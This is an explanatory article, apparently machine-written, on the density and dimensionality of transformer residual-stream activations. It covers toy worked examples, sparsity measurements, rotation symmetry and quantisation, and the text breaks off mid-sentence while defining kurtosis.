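# Activation density and dimensionality in transformer residual streams

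## The residual stream and the vectors in it

Almost all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, typically a few thousand long, and each layer of the network updates the list by adding its output to the numbers already there. The density of the residual stream is the share of its numbers that are not zero. Its dimensionality is, roughly, the number of independent ways in which the list varies from one token to the next. Both matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, because the residual stream holds the intermediate results of that computation.

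The view of the residual stream as a communication channel comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still introduces the transformer in these terms.

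### From a token to a vector

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and copies out that token's row. The row is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bat" starts with identical numbers in a sentence about cricket and in one about caves. Any difference between the two has to come from later layers.

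A vector is a list of numbers. Each entry is a coordinate, and the number of entries is the width, written d. An activation is the value of an internal vector for a particular input. Activations change from text to text, whereas the weights (the numbers in the embedding table and the model's other matrices) stay fixed after training.

In a toy model of width four, small enough to work through by hand, suppose a token has the embedding (2, −3, 1, 1). The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so the dot product of this embedding with (1, 0, 0, 1) is 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3. A linear map takes the dot product of a vector with each row of a matrix. The matrix with rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1, 0) therefore maps the same embedding to the two-coordinate vector (3, −7). Because the map is linear, mapping the sum of two vectors gives the same answer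 as mapping each one and adding the results. Much of what follows relies on this property.

### The additive updates

A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and therefore 64 blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update that every block performs in the Llama family as

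$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the token's vector on arrival at block i and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. (An attention block also needs the vectors of earlier tokens, which this one-token notation leaves out.) The important sign is the plus. The block does not replace the vector; it computes a second vector of the same width and adds it on.

RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation, rescales a vector to a standard length before the block uses it:

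$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Here ‖h‖ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. If the toy model's attention block adds (−3, 1, 1, 3) to the embedding, the result is (−1, −2, 2, 4). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, and √d is 2, so the next block receives the vector multiplied by 2/5, which is (−0.4, −0.8, 0.8, 1.6). Doubling the original vector would leave the normalised one unchanged, so a block's output depends on the proportions among the coordinates and not on their overall size. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which Sun and colleagues drop from the formula because the next matrix can absorb it. The model normalises only the copy that the block receives, and adds the block's output to the unnormalised vector in the stream.

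Attention uses several heads in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Each head maps the normalised vectors linearly into a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. It compares the current token with itself and the earlier tokens to compute positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the tokens' mapped vectors using those weights, and a last linear map returns the result to full width. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads are independent, in that the block's output is the sum of what each head would have added alone.

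Now let the toy model's feed-forward block add (2, 1, 1, 1). The stream then holds (1, −1, 3, 5), and if the model has only one layer, this is the final activation. Written out, it is

(2, −3, 1, 1) + (−3, 1, 1, 3) + (2, 1, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 3, 5),

that is, embedding plus attention output plus feed-forward output. The same unrolling works at any depth:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j)).$$

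At the end of Llama 3.1 8B, the activation is the sum of 65 vectors, one embedding and 64 block outputs. Elhage and colleagues stress that whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

Later terms in the formula depend on earlier ones, because each block computes its output from the sum of everything before it. Removing one early term would therefore change most of the later ones. Recording every block's output during the computation gives the decomposition, but nobody can recover it from the total alone, since (1, −1, 3, 5) can be split into three vectors in infinitely many ways.

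To make a prediction, the model normalises the final activation once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the normalised activation. In the toy model, (1, −1, 3, 5) has length 6 and normalises to (1/3, −1/3, 1, 5/3). If the vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding vectors (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 3), their logits are 2 and 4. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities of about 12% and 88%.

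### Bases and directions

A vector's coordinates depend on the axes used to measure it. For example, the vector (3, 4) has different coordinates along another pair of perpendicular axes, one pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6). Its new coordinates are its dot products with those two directions, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. The vector itself and its length stay the same. Such a set of axes is called a basis, and the standard basis is the one in which the computer stores the model.

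A direction is where a vector points, regardless of its length, and is usually represented by a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation with this unit vector gives how much of the activation lies along the direction. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has length one, and its dot product with the activation (1, −1, 3, 5) is 4. The calculation is the same whether or not the direction coincides with a stored coordinate. Blocks can also read from the stream along any direction, because they do so through linear maps, and a row of a matrix can point anywhere.

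Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In trained models, however, some individual coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and tentatively attributed it to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

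### Inside a feed-forward block

The word "neuron" causes a good deal of confusion here. In a transformer it refers to a hidden unit inside a feed-forward block, and those units are a different set of numbers from the coordinates of the stream. The block in its classic form computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ projects the normalised activation up into a larger space, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and $W_2$ projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets. The neurons are the entries of the vector that σ outputs.

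A block with two stream coordinates and three neurons shows the difference. Suppose the input is (1, −1), the rows of $W_1$ are (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and there are no offsets. The dot products are 1, −2 and 2. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the neurons take the values 1, 0 and 2. The block multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's output vector, a column of $W_2$, and adds up the results. With output vectors (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0.5, −1), the total is 1·(1, 1) + 0·(3, 0) + 2·(0.5, −1) = (2, −1), and the stream moves from (1, −1) to (3, −2). Both coordinates of the stream change even though one of the three neurons has the value zero.

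Most recent models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, which applies two different upward projections, passes one of them through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the results entry by entry. SiLU maps −2 to about −0.24, whereas ReLU maps it to zero, so neuron activations in these models are seldom exactly zero. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 experts, and a router picks four per token, whose combined output still has the full width of the stream.

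Each layer has its own neurons, which pass through a nonlinearity, whereas a residual coordinate is the same slot from the embedding to the last layer and passes through no nonlinearity along the stream. (Some authors, including Sun and colleagues, call the coordinates "channels".) Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, and each of its 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 neurons in total, or 112 per coordinate. Splitting the 65 terms of the final sum as finely as the architecture allows, into separate heads and neurons, makes the activation a sum of about 460,000 vectors in a space with 4,096 coordinates.

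### How wide the stream is

Widths range from under a thousand in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the model card of *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The figures for Meta's newest open model come from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a survey of model designs that Raschka keeps up to date.

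| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | How block outputs accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 24 | 2,880 | plain sum |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 36 | 2,880 | plain sum |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | plain sum |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | plain sum |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | plain sum |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 4,096 | four parallel streams |
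| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | four parallel streams |
| Meta, October 2026 | 816 billion | 62 | 8,192 | sum with learned gates |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | learned weights over earlier outputs |

A model's width doesn't reliably indicate its size. The two gpt-oss models have the same width, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other. Kimi K3, the largest model in the table, is less than half as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. Mixture-of-experts models grow mainly by adding experts, which doesn't change the width of the residual stream.

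The last column shows that some models do not use a plain residual stream. DeepSeek's models use hyper-connections, which keep four vectors per token and mix them at every block, so V4-Pro carries 28,672 numbers per token instead of 7,168. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, which give each block a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with learned weights (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In both designs, each block still takes in and outputs one vector of the ordinary width. But *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of models with hyper-connections, says that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

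### Features, and what a list of numbers shows

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the passage being in French or the current word standing inside quotation marks. In the simplest account of how a model could store features, each one has a feature direction, a fixed vector that is added to the activation in proportion to the feature's value. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activation space, including a curved one, that predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept does not show that the model has no other representation of it. The idea that features are directions is therefore a working assumption, though a very common one.

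In the toy model, let the direction for French be (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the direction for quotation marks be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). If a token has a value of 4 for French and 2 for quotation marks, French contributes (2, −2, 2, 2) and quotation marks contribute (1, 1, 1, −1), so the activation is (3, −1, 3, 1). Someone who knows the two directions can recover exactly 4 and 2 by taking the dot product of the activation with each one. No single coordinate corresponds to French or to quotation marks, because each feature changes all four.

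The arithmetic worked out cleanly because the two directions are perpendicular and were known in advance. In a trained model, nobody knows the directions beforehand, and there may be more of them than there are coordinates. Elhage and colleagues expected residual stream vectors, which have far fewer coordinates than there are neurons before and after them, to be "unusually challenging to interpret". In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 positive and negative numbers, with practically no zeros.

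## What "dense" means and how density is measured

In the strictest sense, a vector is dense if it has practically no zeros. Researchers also use "dense" more loosely, and the same activation can be completely dense by one measure and only half dense by another.

Exact density is the share of a vector's entries that are not zero. The number of non-zero entries is the vector's L0, written ‖h‖₀, so a vector of width d has an exact density of ‖h‖₀/d. The toy activation (1, −1, 3, 5) has an L0 of 4 and an exact density of 1. Most authors report the complement, sparsity, which is the share of entries that are zero.

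Approximate density is the share of entries whose absolute value exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the toy activation is half dense. Doubling the vector to (2, −2, 6, 10) would make it fully dense at the same threshold, even though the next block reads a normalised copy, which would not change. It therefore makes more sense to set the threshold as a fraction of the vector's root mean square. The root mean square is 3 for the original vector and 6 for the doubled one, so with a threshold of half the root mean square, both are half dense.

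Functional density is the share of a vector's entries that the model needs to perform about as well as it does with all of them. To measure it, researchers set the entries smallest in magnitude to zero while the model runs, test the model, and repeat with more entries until performance drops by more than a chosen limit. The result depends on the test and the limit as well as on the vectors.

### Density depends on the basis

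A vector has a density only relative to a basis. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has an exact density of ¼ in the standard basis. Rotating the axes can make them point along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), which are perpendicular and have length one. The vector's dot product with each new axis is ½, so its new coordinates are (½, ½, ½, ½) and its exact density is 1. Its length is still √(¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 1. The rotation also loses no information, since adding up half of each new axis gives back (1, 0, 0, 0).

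A change of basis can also make a dense activation sparse. In the earlier toy example, a token with a value of 4 for French and 2 for quotation marks had the activation (3, −1, 3, 1), which has no zeros. In a basis whose first two axes are the two feature directions, the same activation is (4, 2, 0, 0).

Any single vector is sparse in some basis, because it has just one non-zero coordinate when an axis points along it. Sparsity becomes informative when one fixed set of directions gives few non-zero values for many activations. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find such directions, are meant to achieve this. At least in the residual stream, the number of zeros in the standard basis is little guide to how many features are present, because the architecture allows any other basis to be used equally well.

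Feed-forward neurons, by contrast, have a privileged basis. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector of neuron values before that step would change what the block computes. A neuron whose activation is zero for a token contributes nothing to the block's output for that token.

### Zeros among the feed-forward neurons

Whether neurons produce exact zeros depends mainly on the activation function. With ReLU, a neuron is exactly zero whenever the dot product of its weights with the block's input, plus any bias, is negative. SiLU multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU, which is also common, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both multipliers are positive for every finite z, so the result is zero only when z is zero. Large negative inputs give small outputs. SwiGLU multiplies SiLU's output by a second projection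 of the input, and the product of two non-zero numbers is also non-zero, apart from rounding.

*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) provides a direct comparison of SwiGLU and squared ReLU (the square of ReLU's output). Ge trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.03 billion parameters in which each expert has two parallel branches, one for each activation function, that read the same input. In the squared-ReLU branch, 85.75% of the neuron values were exactly zero. In the SwiGLU branch, 0.00000118% were, or roughly 660 of 56 billion values.

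Larger models with squared ReLU can have even more zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.73% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The share hardly varied across 256 batches of text, with a minimum of 91.76%. In a small model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. The starting value is expected because random weights make negative dot products about as likely as positive ones.

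Training for zeros can make activations much sparser. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU gates and 5,632 neurons per layer. Without a sparsity penalty, an average of 911 neurons per layer were non-zero, so about 84% were zero. They then added an L1 penalty, a term in the training objective that grows with the absolute values of the neurons. With a mild penalty, the average fell below 30, so more than 99% were zero. Mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for the non-sparse baseline.

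Tokens varied widely around that average, and the most active token in a layer often had over ten times as many active neurons as the mean. Fragments of web addresses had the fewest, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those with the most. Sparse neuron activity doesn't make the residual stream sparse, because a block with only 30 active neurons still adds 30 full-width vectors to the stream.

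Exact density also depends on the number format. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that stores activations in eight bits and uses linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention. An eight-bit number has only 256 possible values, so activations close enough to zero are rounded to zero. In the smaller of their two models, which used SiLU and had no special training for sparsity, 1.1% of the feed-forward inputs and 30.1% of the neuron values were exactly zero. They attribute these zeros to the rounding.

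### How the values spread around zero

When activations contain no exact zeros, we can instead measure how many values are close to zero. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plots activations from three depths of Llama 3 8B on ordinary web text. The inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks roughly followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Values inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. Some of the distributions also contained outliers.

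The input to each block is a normalised copy of the stream. Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a non-zero number, so it doesn't create or remove zeros, but the learned scales can change which coordinates are small relative to the others.

If a block input were exactly Gaussian, its exact density would be 100%, because no entry would be exactly zero. About 8% of its entries would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and 38% within half a standard deviation, so its approximate density would be 92% at the first threshold and 62% at the second. For a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the approximate densities would be 87% and 49%.

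Liu and colleagues also derived how much damage it does to drop the small entries. Suppose the entries are independent and Gaussian, and a matrix of independent Gaussian weights multiplies them. Each output is then a sum of entries times weights, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared entries. The relative error in the output is therefore the square root of the share of squared length that was in the dropped entries:

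$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{p - 2t\,\varphi(t)}.$$

Here p is the share of entries dropped, t is the corresponding threshold in standard deviations, and φ is the standard normal density. Dropping the smaller half of the entries requires a t of about 0.67. Those entries hold only 7% of the squared length, so the error is about 27%, compared with 71% for dropping a random half. If the entries are Laplace-distributed, dropping the smaller half gives an error of about 18%, so it should distort values inside a block less than values at its input.

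Real weights and activations are not independent, and an error in one layer carries into the next, so the formula can't be used to predict how zeroing entries throughout a model affects its accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by applying thresholds to the inputs of every matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 68.1% to 66.2% with 40% of entries set to zero, to 63.4% with 50%, and to about 53% with 65%.

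### Critical sparsity

To compare models, it helps to fix the acceptable loss in advance. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, did this for the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, three families of open models. Their top-p rule keeps the smallest set K of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total:

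$$\sum_{i \in K} |v_i| \ge p \sum_i |v_i|.$$

For (1, −1, 3, 5), the absolute values sum to 10. At p = 0.8, the rule keeps 5 and 3 and sets the other two entries to zero. At p = 0.9, it also keeps either 1 or −1, leaving one zero. The number of zeros can differ from token to token, and if one entry is far larger than the rest, nearly all the others would be set to zero.

For each of a range of values of p, they applied the rule with that p in every layer and recorded the average share of zeros and the accuracy on nine tasks. A model's critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Functional density at this tolerance is one minus the critical sparsity. The table gives their values for the pretrained models, before instruction tuning. The last column multiplies the width by the share of input coordinates that remain.

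| Model | Width | Critical sparsity, block input | Critical sparsity, neurons | Input coordinates kept (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 28.5% | 50.2% | 820 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 34.6% | 58.6% | 1,670 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 43.0% | 69.5% | 2,190 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 50.8% | 74.1% | 2,640 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 28.1% | 44.4% | 1,470 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 35.9% | 49.6% | 1,970 |
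| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 37.3% | 51.9% | 2,570 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 42.0% | 46.5% | 520 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 40.1% | 50.5% | 920 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 39.4% | 71.2% | 1,240 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 47.9% | 61.0% | 1,870 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 47.4% | 71.7% | 2,690 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 54.1% | 65.7% | 2,350 |

In every model, a larger share of the neuron values than of the block inputs can be removed, as the shapes of the distributions suggest. Critical sparsity also tends to rise with model size. The trend is clear in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 but uneven in Qwen2.5, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to how irregularly depth and width grow across that family. Gemma 3 27B needs a smaller fraction of its input coordinates than the 1B model does, but still about three times as many of them.

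A smooth nonlinearity does not by itself make values easier to drop. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate values, which have just passed through SiLU, have a critical sparsity of 28.0%, lower than that of the block input. Training also affects critical sparsity. In Gemma 3 27B, instruction tuning raises it from 50.8% to 59.9% at the block input and from 74.1% to 84.1% for the neurons. These figures are averages over tasks, and individual tasks differ considerably.

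All of these models were trained with complete vectors. Richter and colleagues instead put a trainable threshold in front of every linear projection and penalised non-zero values during further training. In their smaller model, the share of zeros at the feed-forward input rose from 1.1% to 63.8%, and average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 41.2%. A stronger penalty raised the share of zeros to 79.1% and lowered accuracy to 39.7%.

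### What the small entries do

Top-p selects coordinates separately for each token, and a coordinate that is small for one token may be large for another, so the table does not show that half the coordinates in a large model are superfluous. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this in the neurons of one layer of Llama 2 7B. For a single text, they could set about 60% of the values to zero. When four texts had to share the same set of dropped neurons, they could drop only about 38% for the same error. As the number of texts grows, the procedure becomes permanent removal of neurons, which is a much stricter test.

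These experiments also remove entries only from the copy that a block reads, so the small values remain in the stream and later blocks still receive them. Deleting them from the stream at every layer could cause a larger loss.

Small entries can still matter for reading out features. In the toy activation (3, −1, 3, 1), the two entries of size 1 account for only a tenth of the squared length. Setting them to zero gives (3, 0, 3, 0), whose dot products with the French and quotation-mark directions are both 3. The original dot products were 4 and 2, so we can no longer tell which feature is stronger.

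The four-coordinate example exaggerates the problem. For a direction unrelated to the dropped part, the typical error is the length of that part divided by √d. If a vector has 4,096 Gaussian coordinates and loses the smaller half, the error is about 0.4% of the vector's length. That hardly affects a strong feature but could be larger than a faint one, and a broad question-answering benchmark might not show the difference. A 1% tolerance on accuracy is reasonable for speeding up a model, but it is a weak guarantee for interpretability because two activations can lead to the same answer without containing the same information.

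### Sparse experts and activations that "grow dense"

A "sparse" mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for any given token, because the router leaves most of the experts idle. This does not directly affect how many zeros an activation contains. Routing and activation sparsity are separate ways to reduce computation, and a model can have either without the other. In Ge's largest model, the router picks three of 68 experts and each layer adds one that is always on, yet the SwiGLU values inside the chosen experts contain almost no zeros. Szatkowski and colleagues also measured critical sparsity inside the experts of a Qwen3 model and found levels at least comparable to those of ordinary feed-forward blocks.

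A different confusion comes from *Transformer Dynamics*, in which Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report that residual stream activations "grow dense" over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples, before each of the 64 blocks, and averaged each coordinate over the samples. Most of the averages were small in the early layers and grew in magnitude with depth, usually keeping the same sign. They didn't count zeros, and the result doesn't imply that early activations have more of them.

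An average of signed values can understate a coordinate's size. A coordinate that is 3 for one text and −3 for another averages to zero, although it is large both times. The growth could also come from the whole vector getting longer. Approximate density would then rise at a fixed threshold but stay the same at a threshold proportional to the root mean square.

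## Why almost no coordinate is zero

Every block of a transformer writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, and nothing afterwards sets a coordinate back to zero. There is also no obvious reason for training to favour zeros, because rotating the whole stream and the weights together does not change what the model computes. The coordinates in trained models are less even than this symmetry suggests, because a few are very large, but the others are still non-zero.

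### Full-width updates and exact cancellation

Attention and feed-forward blocks both end in a linear map back to the full width of the stream. Coordinate k of a block's output is the dot product of row k of that map's matrix with the map's input. In a feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B, each row has 14,336 entries, one per neuron. The entries start as random numbers and change in many small steps during training, so practically none is exactly zero. The output is therefore dense even when most of the neurons are zero.

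By the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a coordinate is the sum of one number from the embedding and 64 from the blocks. The sum is zero only if the last number added is exactly the negative of the total so far. If the numbers varied continuously, the chance of that would be zero. The stream also doesn't pass through a function like ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between blocks.

Rounding makes exact cancellation possible, though rare. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between 1 and 2. If a stream coordinate and its update are both Gaussian with the same spread, they cancel exactly about once in a thousand times, which gives three or four zeros in a vector of 4,096. If the update is a tenth as large as the coordinate, the expected number of zeros is below one. The next block's output then makes any zeros nonzero. Coarser formats, such as the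 eight-bit one in Richter and colleagues' model, produce more zeros.

### Rotating the stream and the weights together

So zeros do not arise by accident. Training also does little to push coordinates towards zero, because the rotation symmetry means that, to a good approximation, doing so would neither improve the model's predictions nor lower a penalty on its weights.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors and so preserves their lengths and dot products. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. To rotate a model, replace each embedding vector e with Qe, each matrix W that writes to the stream with QW, and each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. The stream then holds Qh wherever it used to hold h. Since Qh has the same length as h, normalising it gives

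$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Qh}{\lVert Qh \rVert} = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h),$$

and a reading matrix computes

$$WQ^{\top}\,Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

Every block therefore works internally on exactly the same numbers as before. Its output enters the stream rotated by Q, like everything else there, and the unembedding matrix removes the rotation at the end. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this as a theorem. Because block outputs add up in a single stream, the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) stresses.

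The toy model has the final activation (1, −1, 3, 5) and the unembedding vectors (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 3). Let the rows of Q be (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Multiplying by Q changes the activation to (4, −4, 2, 0), which still has length 6, and the unembedding vectors to (2, 1, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 0, −3). Normalisation divides the activation by 3, so the logits are (8 − 4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2 and (12 + 0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 4, the same as before. The rotation introduces a zero into an activation that had none without changing the predictions, so training on prediction error alone favours neither version.

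The symmetry is exact only if the model uses RMSNorm and its learned scales, or gains, are folded into the matrix that reads the normalised vector. Gains multiply each coordinate separately, so applying them before a rotation gives a different result from applying them afterwards. Real implementations also add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *GLF-Q* (2026), which applies the same rotation to image models, shows that this constant makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues describe the freedom more broadly, as any invertible linear change of coordinates, but stretching the stream would change the length that the normalisation divides by.

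*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives two cases in which the symmetry fails. Some models normalise a block's output, gains included, just before adding it to the stream, so the block has no later matrix to fold the gains into. Other models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the symmetry covers only rotations that preserve or reverse this direction. SliceGPT removes this restriction by moving the subtraction into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs. Even without this change, the direction (1, 1, …, 1) lies at the same angle to every axis, so it gives no single coordinate a special role.

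Most training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and acts much like a penalty on the sum of their squares (an L2 penalty). Rotating a matrix does not change that sum. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) derives this in one line:

$$\lVert WQ^{\top} \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(QW^{\top}WQ^{\top}) = \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

An L1 penalty on the activations, like the one that Cetin and colleagues put on neurons, would favor some rotations of a vector over others. The absolute values in (4, −4, 2, 0) and in its rotation (1, −1, 3, 5) each add up to 10, but those in (6, 0, 0, 0), another rotation of the same vector, add up to only 6. Ordinary training puts no such penalty on the stream.

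### How a feature spreads over the coordinates

Vectors will be dense as long as feature directions are unrelated to the coordinate axes, because only very special directions have zeros in the standard basis. If such a direction has length one in a residual stream of width d, its squared coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. At a width of 4,096, that is 1/64. When the feature has a value of 8, it raises some coordinates and lowers others, typically by about 1/8.

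One can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length one. With 4,096 coordinates, fewer than 1% would be smaller than a hundredth of the typical size, and the largest would be a little under four times the typical size. If an activation contained 100 features with random directions, each with a value of 1, every coordinate would be a sum of small contributions from all 100, and its typical size would be about √100/64, or 0.16.

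The cancellation argument applies to any transformer with a plain residual stream, however it was trained. The 1/√d estimate is weaker because it assumes that feature directions are unrelated to the coordinate axes. The symmetry shows only that the loss doesn't favor any particular orientation relative to those axes.

### Rotation as a tool for compression

Engineers use the symmetry to quantise models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow at most 16 levels. A simple method assigns the top level to the largest entry of a vector and rounds the other entries to evenly spaced levels, so one very large coordinate makes the spacing coarse for the others. With levels from −7 to 7, the vector (8, 0.5, −0.5, 1) has a spacing of 8/7 and rounds to (8, 0, 0, 1.14). The matrix Q from the toy example rotates the original vector to (4.5, 4, 4.5, 3), which has a spacing of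 0.64 and rounds to (4.5, 3.86, 4.5, 3.21). The rotation reduces the length of the rounding error from 0.72 to 0.26.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole models. It rotates the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d, so a spike on one coordinate spreads in equal amounts over all of them. This rotation is multiplied into the weights beforehand, so it adds no computation when the model runs. That isn't possible inside the feed-forward blocks, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the model has to carry out an extra rotation there as it runs. With weights, activations and stored attention values all at four bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks.

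SpinQuant, a successor to QuaRot, learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried both methods on a conventionally trained model with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding to four bits gave a perplexity of about 14,500, compared with 16.6 for QuaRot and 14.9 for SpinQuant. *SmoothRot* (2025) also scales each coordinate separately, because rotation alone does not sufficiently flatten the extreme values inside the feed-forward blocks, some of which exceed 1,000.

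These methods preserve the outputs because the symmetry holds in real models. But a random rotation would change little if the coordinates were already as even as those of a random direction, so the gap between 14,500 and 16.6 is a sign that training has made the standard basis unlike a randomly chosen one.

### Anthropic's experiments on the standard basis

Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked why such large values line up with the axes. They ran a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280 on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and counted any value in the stream above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. The number of coordinates that ever held an outlier grew with depth, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, or about 2% to 5% of the width.

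A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one activation, with mean μ, it is

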